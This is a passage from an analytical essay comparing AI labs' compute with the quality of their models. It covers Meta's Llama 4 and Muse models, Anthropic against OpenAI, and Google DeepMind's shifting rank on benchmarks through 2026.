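| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | about 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

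Maverick's figure in this table leaves out most of the compute behind it, because Meta distilled the model from Behemoth. Maverick therefore looks very efficient. It used a third less compute than V3, and Meta reported comparable results in reasoning and coding. Behemoth alone took about 16 times as much compute as V3. By the scaling law, Behemoth should have been about ten months ahead of V3 if Meta's methods had been as good as DeepSeek's.

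Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the run would take about seven weeks. Each chip was at least as fast as those DeepSeek used to train V3, which did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Slow or idle hardware, one possible explanation for xAI's slump, therefore doesn't explain what happened to Behemoth.

Outside assessments of the two released models were much less favourable than Meta's. In *Meta Superintelligence*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) judged that neither was the best model of its size and that Meta now trailed DeepSeek among open-weight developers. Meta compared Maverick with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and V3, none of which is a reasoning model, although DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 more than two months earlier.

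Meta also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, the user-voted ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena. The score came from an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the model people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version later ranked far lower, so the 1417 score is poor evidence of how good Maverick was.

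Meta reported that its unfinished Behemoth model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but never released it. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. Both accounts could be true, since a model can do well on a few chosen tests and badly elsewhere, but outsiders could not test Behemoth themselves.

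### Why Behemoth failed

Patel and colleagues give the most detailed explanation, blaming the training data, poor coordination and two design choices. They present these causes as their own beliefs and don't name their sources, so the details are uncertain.

The first design choice was chunked attention, which handles long texts with less computation. It divides the text into blocks and compares each token only with earlier tokens in the same block. For a text of 100,000 tokens, blocks of 10,000 would cut the number of comparisons from about 5 billion to 500 million. Meta wanted its models to handle very long inputs and advertised a limit of 10 million tokens for Scout.

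The disadvantage is that the first token in each block has no access to the text before it. Some of Behemoth's layers did cover the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of them. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its argument can lose coherence when the text crosses from one block to the next. They believe Meta lacked the tests of long inputs that would have revealed this.

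The second choice concerned how the model assigns tokens to experts. Behemoth initially used expert-choice routing, which reverses the selection in V3, so that each expert takes a fixed number of tokens:

tokens per expert = experts per token × tokens in the batch / number of experts

With 128,000 tokens in a batch, 16 experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert processes the 8,000 tokens that suit it best. Every expert then has the same amount of work, which keeps the chips busy. But several experts may process the same token while another token gets none. The method also works badly when the model is writing an answer, because the model produces one token at a time, so there are few tokens to select from for each expert. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta changed to the usual method partway through training, which produced a worse model than using that method from the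 start would have.

During the run, Meta also switched from public collections of web pages to pages it had gathered with its own software. The new data should have been better, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates at such a large scale. Patel and colleagues also say that OpenAI, DeepSeek and the other leading labs trained on YouTube videos and that Meta didn't.

Poor coordination may explain how so many problems got into one model. Patel and colleagues describe competing research groups with no leader who could choose between them, and design changes that nobody had properly tested separately. Labs do smaller training runs partly to catch such problems, and Meta had enough chips to do many of these runs.

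Meta's own account supports part of this explanation. Meta said it had to overhaul its methods for the later stages of training because Behemoth was so large. It also found that too much fine-tuning on examples could limit how much a model improved through reinforcement learning, and it discarded 95% of the fine-tuning examples for Behemoth. Patel and colleagues considered Meta very far behind in reinforcement learning, which was the main method behind R1 and o1.

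Both design choices were attempts to save compute. DeepSeek also took risks to save compute, and its methods worked. Meta's greater supply of chips didn't keep it from choosing the wrong methods, but it meant Meta could withstand a failed run of this size.

### How many chips the Llama team had

Meta's total number of chips overstates what the Llama team could use, because the company needs many of them to choose which ads and posts to show users. Epoch AI notes that these recommendation systems are large Transformers and are very good at keeping people on Meta's apps. In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of its capital spending still supported this core business. Meta earns money immediately from chips that improve advertising, but may never earn any from those that train an open-weight model.

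No public figure shows how many chips the Llama team had, so this is a rough estimate. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. If Meta's fleet grew at the same rate, it had about 770,000 at the start of 2025. The Llama team would have had about 380,000 with half of these, or 190,000 with a quarter. Some chips wouldn't have been running yet, so the true numbers may be lower.

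Even 190,000 chips is six times the number in Behemoth's cluster and nearly four times SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, which shared its chips with a hedge fund. The chips Meta needed for its advertising business therefore can't explain why Llama 4 trailed DeepSeek's models.

The number of chips available to the Llama team may help explain why Meta trailed OpenAI. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025, and the Llama team may have had about as many or only half as many. Patel and colleagues thought that Meta had too few chips per researcher, and they named compute and talent as its two main weaknesses. A large research staff with competing projects can use many chips without producing a good model.

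### Buying researchers and data

In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and began recruiting for it himself. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the labs. Kan and colleagues describe the investment as mainly a way to hire Wang and Scale's best staff. Some of those staff specialised in designing difficult tests for AI models and had helped create one such test, Humanity's Last Exam. Meta had lacked this expertise when it trained Behemoth.

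Meta also made researchers some of the largest pay offers in the industry's history. Patel and colleagues report that a typical offer was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the researchers' peers earned. Some people at OpenAI turned down offers of $1 billion. IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* gives a lower figure of more than $100 million for some packages. By the end of June 2025, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. It also recruited the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and spent more than $1 billion to buy out their venture fund.

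These sums are small beside the cost of chips. If all 14 researchers received the typical offer, they would cost $700 million a year. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to a Reuters report that 卜 cites in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*. The researchers would cost less than half a percent of that, so they would be worth the money if they made even slightly better use of the chips.

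In 2026 Meta turned to data for reinforcement learning. To practise a job such as fixing software or building a financial model, an AI model needs what developers call an environment, which consists of a task, a simulated workplace with the right tools, and a way to check the result. Outside contractors often make the tasks too artificial because they focus on making them hard enough for the latest models. Meta began recording its employees' screens, typing and mouse movements, which show what real office work involves. After employees objected, Meta strengthened the privacy protections and let them pause the recording for half an hour at a time.

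In late May Meta also announced that about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its recent graduates, would build tasks and environments full-time. If each works 40 hours a week, that is about 1.6 million hours a quarter. Mercor, a large supplier of this work to AI labs, reported 2.5 million hours for the second quarter of 2026. New Market Pitch's *What is happening inside Meta's AI unit?*, citing WIRED, puts the whole Applied AI group at about 6,500 engineers and product managers.

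The hours don't measure the quality of the tasks. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a start-up that makes environments, expects engineers who earn over $400,000 a year to make only one good task a week each. At that rate, Meta's 3,000 engineers would make about 150,000 tasks a year. Kan and colleagues think the Meta engineers' work is probably better than Mercor's average, but many of these engineers are new graduates reassigned to this job, while Mercor can look for specialists in each field.

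Meta was buying far more compute at the same time, so the effects of talent and data on its recovery can't be separated from the effect of compute. It was building five data centre clusters of at least a gigawatt each, some in tent-like structures that are quicker to build. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Even counting only the sites most clearly intended for Meta Superintelligence Labs, they expected Meta's training compute to be comparable to that of the other two labs.

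### The Muse models

In April 2026, a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the expensive team at its new labs. Unlike Llama, Muse Spark was closed. It did worse on most benchmarks than two open-weight models released at about the same time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although both of those labs had much less compute than Meta.

The next versions improved quickly:

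| Model | Release in 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Behind V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 in SemiAnalysis's brief tests |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By early August | Better than Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 62 on the Intelligence Index at the time |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 on a revised version of the index |
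| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 44 on version 5 |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | 36 on version 5 |

Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's best result. Only two models, both Anthropic's, scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). However, that score came from a version available only to Meta's partners, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it within days.

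*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index on 12 October, ahead of Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, on which Astra scored 57 and no Meta model scored above 50. Muse Wonder Full had gone from 3 points ahead of Astra to at least 7 behind, though neither model had changed. Chinese models also lost ground when the index changed, so Meta's models may share their weakness on unfamiliar tests.

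Meta's Muse Wonder scored higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the office-work test AA-Briefcase, 1659 to 1609, which fits Meta's investment in office tasks. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of direct comparisons. Carbon was far ahead on Artificial Analysis' overall index, though, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which reports both results.

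Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, shows a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that it matched the much larger Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of knowledge work. Its overall cost per task was about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's. But it answered 21% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, the lowest share among similar models, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. A model can learn how to do a job from practice tasks without learning many facts.

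The new data could also have helped, since Muse Spark 1.3 came out about three months after Meta reassigned the 3,000 engineers. But by then the researchers Meta hired in 2025 had had a year to work together, and new data centres were opening. Any of these could account for much of the improvement.

### The forecast that Meta would pass Google

On 9 July 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote that it was "very possible" that Meta would have better models than Google within six months. They argued that Meta was the only large technology company on course to be world-class in data, talent and compute. A later version of the article omits the sentence about passing Google, but SemiAnalysis didn't abandon the prediction. In August, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) quoted a note to clients that called Meta passing Google "likely" by the end of the year. They also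 put Google's chance of ever having the best model again at basically zero.

Some press accounts made the July forecast sound more certain than it was. 卜 wrote that SemiAnalysis predicted Meta would overtake Google within six months, while Webull wrote, closer to the original, that Meta could do so.

The two companies changed places several times that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Google's best model | Meta's best model | Ahead |
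|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Outside the top three | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 | Meta |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 | Outside the top three labs | Google |
| 12 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Meta |
| 27 October (version 5) | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | 50 or below | Google, or level |
| 28 October (version 5) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | 50 or below | Google |

If the forecast meant that Meta would be ahead at some point, it came true in less than two months. By early December, it looked likely to fail if it meant that Meta would be ahead when the six months ended on 9 January 2027, because Carbon had risen to 60 and Muse Wonder had scored 44 in November. Limits on who could use the models don't clearly favour either company in this comparison, because Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users at first, and Meta also restricted its best models.

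SemiAnalysis was more wrong about Google than about Meta. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model 12 points ahead of Google's previous best, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Carbon took first place less than three months after SemiAnalysis had ruled this out. Kan and colleagues argued in July that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its current position. Meta improved quickly, but Google's best score on version 5 rose by 9 points between two models released four weeks apart.

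## Anthropic and OpenAI

Meta's AI lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but of the two, only Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet by August 2026 Anthropic had the best model on the Intelligence Index. A lab can evidently overcome a moderate disadvantage in compute. It is harder to say how large a disadvantage Anthropic overcame, because its compute was growing faster than OpenAI's, partly as a result of strong sales of its models.

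### How large the gap was

OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which would put Anthropic's bill at about $6.6 billion, or 41% of OpenAI's. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025. Both ratios could be right, because Anthropic's stock of chips grew quickly during the year and its Amazon chips were relatively cheap.

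Press reports give separate figures for training. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report that put Anthropic's 2024 spending on training servers at $1.5 billion, when OpenAI was on track to spend as much as $3 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* gives $4.1 billion for Anthropic, about half of what OpenAI expected to spend on research and training. The 2026 spending figure for Anthropic below assumes that it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third.

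| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training servers, 2024 | $1.5 billion | up to $3 billion | up to 2 times |
| Research and training compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $9 billion (projected) | 2.2 times |
| Cloud bill, 2025 | about $6.6 billion | $16 billion | 2.4 times |
| H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 1.19 million | 1.74 million | 1.5 times |
| Compute spending, 2026 | about $29 billion | $50 billion (planned) | 1.7 times |

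According to the scaling law, having 1.5 to 2.4 times as much training compute is equivalent to between six weeks and three months of frontier progress.

The gap was partly Anthropic's choice. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Two months earlier, Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of taking too much risk. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to spend about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, according to Muppidi in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*.

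The two labs also used their compute differently. OpenAI served around a billion people, most of them consumers, which took roughly half its compute in 2025. Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and coding has been its strongest product. Subtracting the training figures from the cloud bills leaves about $7 billion for serving users at OpenAI and $2.5 billion at Anthropic, so OpenAI's advantage was larger there than in developing models. OpenAI also built Sora, a video generator, but public figures don't show how much compute that took.

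### When Anthropic caught up

Anthropic first took the lead in coding. According to Josh You's comments in Transformer, OpenAI apparently considered Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model from October 2024, better at coding than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic's models had been consistently outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Anthropic held this lead while its cloud bill was about 40% of OpenAI's.

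On overall scores, the change came later. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 on composite benchmarks in August 2025, and in April 2026 Artificial Analysis was still measuring open-weight models' lag against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places on the Intelligence Index, and in August Anthropic was clearly first. OpenAI tied Anthropic in September, but Anthropic led again by 1 point in October and 3 points in November.

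Anthropic does less well on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI led by 2 points in September, and a newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), reports that the labs' best public models were tied at about 174 in late November. Anthropic had therefore caught up by the autumn of 2026 on this index, and by that summer on the other. Whether it has passed OpenAI depends on the index used.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

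Models from the same lab are easier to compare than models from different labs because their staff and methods differ less. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after its largest known pretraining run at the time. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who explained that the run needed more chips than any one of the company's clusters could supply, so OpenAI had to train the model across several.

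The extra pretraining compute improved GPT-4.5 about as much as expected. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated the return on pretraining compute from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, then predicted how a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute would perform. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

A tenfold increase in compute is worth only about eight and a half months of frontier progress, but GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. In the meantime, other models had improved through better methods at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 also cost 10 to 15 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it as its best model within six months.

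Epoch AI thinks the replacement, GPT-5, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither figure, so the claim can only be checked against estimates. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 implies that GPT-5 took about 6 or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 8 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is from slightly more than GPT-5's to about five times as much. Epoch AI also estimated GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, and that figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would make the two models roughly equal. It is less useful here because the question is how well compute predicts those scores.

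GPT-5 therefore probably used less compute, but the margin could be small. It is much clearer that OpenAI departed from its earlier practice of increasing training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4.

OpenAI could do this because, with the new methods of reasoning training, a chip used for that training was at first worth about a hundred used for pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million for its post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. On Epoch AI's figures, tripling post-training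 would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million.

A return that high couldn't last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months. Each further tripling would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. xAI had already reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025.

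According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, its largest model, because experiments on a model of that size take more time and compute, and because it lacked enough suitable training data. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic to release something soon. If Epoch AI is right, a shortage of research compute helped keep GPT-5 small, even though OpenAI probably had more compute than almost any other lab.

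OpenAI has since published a measure of its models' quality before post-training. The measure is log perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token in a text. By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, it fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex, then dropped to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the perplexity of its base models barely improved. Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, and much of the compute went to experiments and users. The steep drop in perplexity in 2026 fits Epoch AI's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger training runs after learning to use the new methods at scale, although better data could also have contributed. A lab's chips may take a year or more to improve its base models.

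### Revenue and the shortage of chips

Good models bring in revenue, which pays for chips that help make the next model. Compute and model quality could therefore be correlated even if compute did little to improve models. Anthropic is a good test because both its revenue and its compute grew enormously. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year.

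The quarterly figures show whether revenue or compute spending grew first. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the revenue, and *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese news brief, gives the share spent on compute and infrastructure. The first-quarter figures below are calculated from Anthropic's growth rate and its half-year compute spending.

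| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Change | Compute spending | Change | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.8 billion | – | about $3.3 billion | – | about 70% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +144% | $5.6 billion | about +70% | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | +47% | $9.9 billion | about +77% | 58% |

Revenue rose faster than compute spending in the second quarter, but compute spending rose faster than revenue in the third. This would be expected if higher revenue funded chip purchases after a short delay. Three quarters are too few to prove that, and the third-quarter jump in compute spending partly reflects higher prices.

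During the delay, Anthropic couldn't meet demand. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) described heavy users of AI tools who hit their limits after a few prompts and planned their workdays around off-peak hours. Anthropic had lowered its peak-time limits for individual subscribers. In May, when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, it removed those reductions and doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*.

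Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the shortage to promote itself to investors, writing to them in April that its larger capacity was an advantage over Anthropic. The following week, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

Anthropic could have relaxed the limits sooner by moving chips from research to customers. Serving customers took less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore lost sales and goodwill, but the shortage may have done little to slow its next model. A lab that needed most of its chips to serve users would have been short of chips for research too.

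Getting chips immediately also cost more than usual. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute capacity, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It attributed its $567 million operating loss that quarter mainly to this short-term capacity. But a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations was larger than the loss, so the company could afford the expensive chips.

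A lab can get chips through its revenue or through investors who expect it to succeed. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

The largest part, $34.5 billion, is for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with partial support from Google.

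These loans show that a lab can get chips before it has earned the money for them. Other labs may not be able to do the same, because lenders had seen Anthropic's revenue grow ninefold in 2025 and two large suppliers shared the risk. The loans can't explain Anthropic's lead in the summer of 2026, because most of the TPUs will help with later models. The lenders are paying out the TPU money in stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due by the summer of 2027.

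Anthropic led in coding before most of its money came in. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). At least part of the link between Anthropic's chips and its models therefore exists because good models brought in the money for chips.

### Whether compute caught up first

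A sceptic could reply that Anthropic's models caught up only when its compute did, and the overall scores partly support this. Anthropic reached the top of the Intelligence Index in mid-2026, after narrowing the gap in chips, and tied with OpenAI on Epoch's index in November, when the two labs had about the same compute.

The reply doesn't explain the coding lead, and it only partly explains what happened in the summer. Anthropic must have developed Claude Fable 5 mostly in the first half of 2026 or earlier, and it spent $8.9 billion on compute in that half-year. If OpenAI's spending rose steadily, it spent about $18 billion of its planned $50 billion in the same months, twice as much as Anthropic. The gap was probably smaller in chips than in spending, but OpenAI still had the advantage while Anthropic was building the model that caught up with it.

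Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion, though outsiders can see little of it. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace. The estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress over the preceding year and a half, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

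Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. Including other labs' models reduces the estimate to 1.4 times, which is consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

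Research compute, the cause Tadepalli stresses, could still explain Anthropic's fast improvement even with training compute ruled out. METR's main explanation is help from AI, which also depends on chips. So the sceptic may be right that Anthropic couldn't have improved so fast without getting many more chips, even though it had fewer than OpenAI.

The case suggests only that a lab can overcome a twofold to threefold gap in compute for a while. By the scaling law, such a gap amounts to a lead of two and a half to four months, which a lab can make up with a better method or by concentrating on one valuable skill, as Anthropic did with coding. A tenfold gap is much harder to make up, and Anthropic probably never faced one in the years these figures cover. If OpenAI's spending tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, it spent about $1.8 billion in 2023, around four times as much as Anthropic.

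Anthropic had to keep up on 40% of OpenAI's budget for only a limited time. Outside forecasts in spring 2026 gave each lab 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, and the December estimate is also equal, at 1.8 million B300-equivalents each.

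## Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from companies that also build their own models. Google, the largest of these, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet for much of 2026 its models trailed those of labs with far fewer chips. Microsoft and Amazon have never had a leading model. One reason is that all three companies use much of their compute to serve cloud customers, including rival labs. But Google's rank has changed too quickly for its chip supply to fully explain it.

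### How much of Google's compute DeepMind can use

Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, said in March 2026 that half or just over half of its machine-learning compute that year would go to Google Cloud, according to a transcript that Alphabet (2026) published. With an even split, and with Gemini's cloud use counted as DeepMind's, the calculation is:

DeepMind's compute = half of Google's total + Gemini use through Cloud − other internal uses

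Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, half of which is 2 million. If Gemini's cloud customers used 400,000 and Google's other internal systems, such as search and advertising, used 800,000, DeepMind would have had 1.6 million (2 million plus 400,000 minus 800,000), slightly less than OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million. Epoch AI doesn't know either amount but guesses that the other internal systems used more than Gemini's cloud customers.

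This comparison also favours DeepMind, because OpenAI's figure leaves out the chips that serve its models through Microsoft's cloud. Including them would bring OpenAI to about 2.1 million. Excluding such chips for both labs, DeepMind had more than OpenAI only if Google's other internal systems used less than 300,000, or 7.5% of Google's running compute. That share seems low for a huge advertising company, since Meta used about half its chips for recommendations in mid-2025. OpenAI therefore probably had at least as much compute as DeepMind. Ranking OpenAI first would raise the rank correlation among the five American labs from 0.5 to 0.6.

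### Cloud customers against Gemini

Ashkenazi said Google allocates its chips by adding up the demand from each part of the business and estimating the return on each investment, then reallocates compute if demand changes. Gemini is harder to value this way than a cloud contract, because a better model helps many products at once. Google Cloud had more demand than it could supply at the end of several consecutive quarters, so giving DeepMind more chips meant turning away paying customers.

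Google's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Kan and colleagues estimated Gemini's revenue in the previous quarter at an annual rate of $12 billion, or about $3 billion a quarter. This figure understates Gemini's value to Google, because the model also supports the search business, which earned $63 billion in the third quarter.

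Kan and colleagues argue that Gemini and Google Cloud competed for chips and that Cloud won. They estimate that Google will sell more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to those Anthropic rents. Google can move its own TPUs between teams, but it can't take back chips it has sold. SpaceX, by contrast, can end its lease to Anthropic at short notice.

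DeepMind also has to serve many users. The Gemini app reached 1 billion users in 2026. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the capacity to serve users now mattered even more than the compute used to create models. Semafor argued that Google's products don't need the most powerful models, and that running such models for everyone would be extremely expensive. Google's releases in mid-2026 fit this view. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that the company had released a series of smaller, cheaper models while its flagship had yet to appear.

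### Google's rank from 2023 to 2026

Google has led several times, but never for long. The table combines user votes from Chatbot Arena with test scores, so it shows the main changes more reliably than it shows small differences.

| Date | Google's best model | Position | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | 6th | Chatbot Arena |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental version | 1st | Chatbot Arena |
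| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | Chatbot Arena |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just behind Grok 4 | Intelligence Index |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8th or 9th, by SemiAnalysis's count | Intelligence Index |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Among the top three labs | Intelligence Index |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | Intelligence Index v5 |
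| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | Intelligence Index v5 |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Kan and colleagues say that the release led OpenAI's chief executive to declare a "code red". The investment firm Bridgewater attributed the model's success to scale, calling it the first to make effective use of much more pretraining compute than GPT-4o. Google hasn't published the compute figure needed to test this claim. GPT-4.5 had shown that more pretraining isn't enough to keep a model in front, so Gemini 3 Pro probably also needed up-to-date methods for the later stages of training.

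Google then fell from first place to eighth or ninth in about eight months, even though it was adding chips. Alphabet spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. Most of the 2026 money was for cloud customers and DeepMind's compute, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). DeepMind's share of the new chips isn't public, so a shortage inside the lab could have contributed to the slump.

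Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), which draws on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees, reports that poor morale was also contributing to late releases. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and Google later cancelled it, according to Kan and colleagues. They also describe many departures, especially of reinforcement learning researchers.

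On 5 August Google replaced Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, with Koray Kavukcuoglu as head of the lab. Three engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing some of its independence from Google (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still listed "world-class compute" among the company's strengths in his message to staff, published with Hassabis's in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

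Gemini 4 Argon reached selected users only eight weeks after the change in leadership. Eight weeks is too little time to plan and train a large model from scratch, so much of the work must have taken place under Hassabis. The model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's last model above the Flash class and came out more than seven months earlier. It was only eighth among individual models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, because Anthropic and OpenAI each had several strong ones.

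Like SemiAnalysis, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) underestimated Google. It had considered Google far behind, and Argon became generally available five months before the earliest date in its forecast range. On 16 October FutureSearch updated its forecast to expect a Gemini model to take first place around November 2027, but Gemini 4 Carbon did so 12 days after the update.

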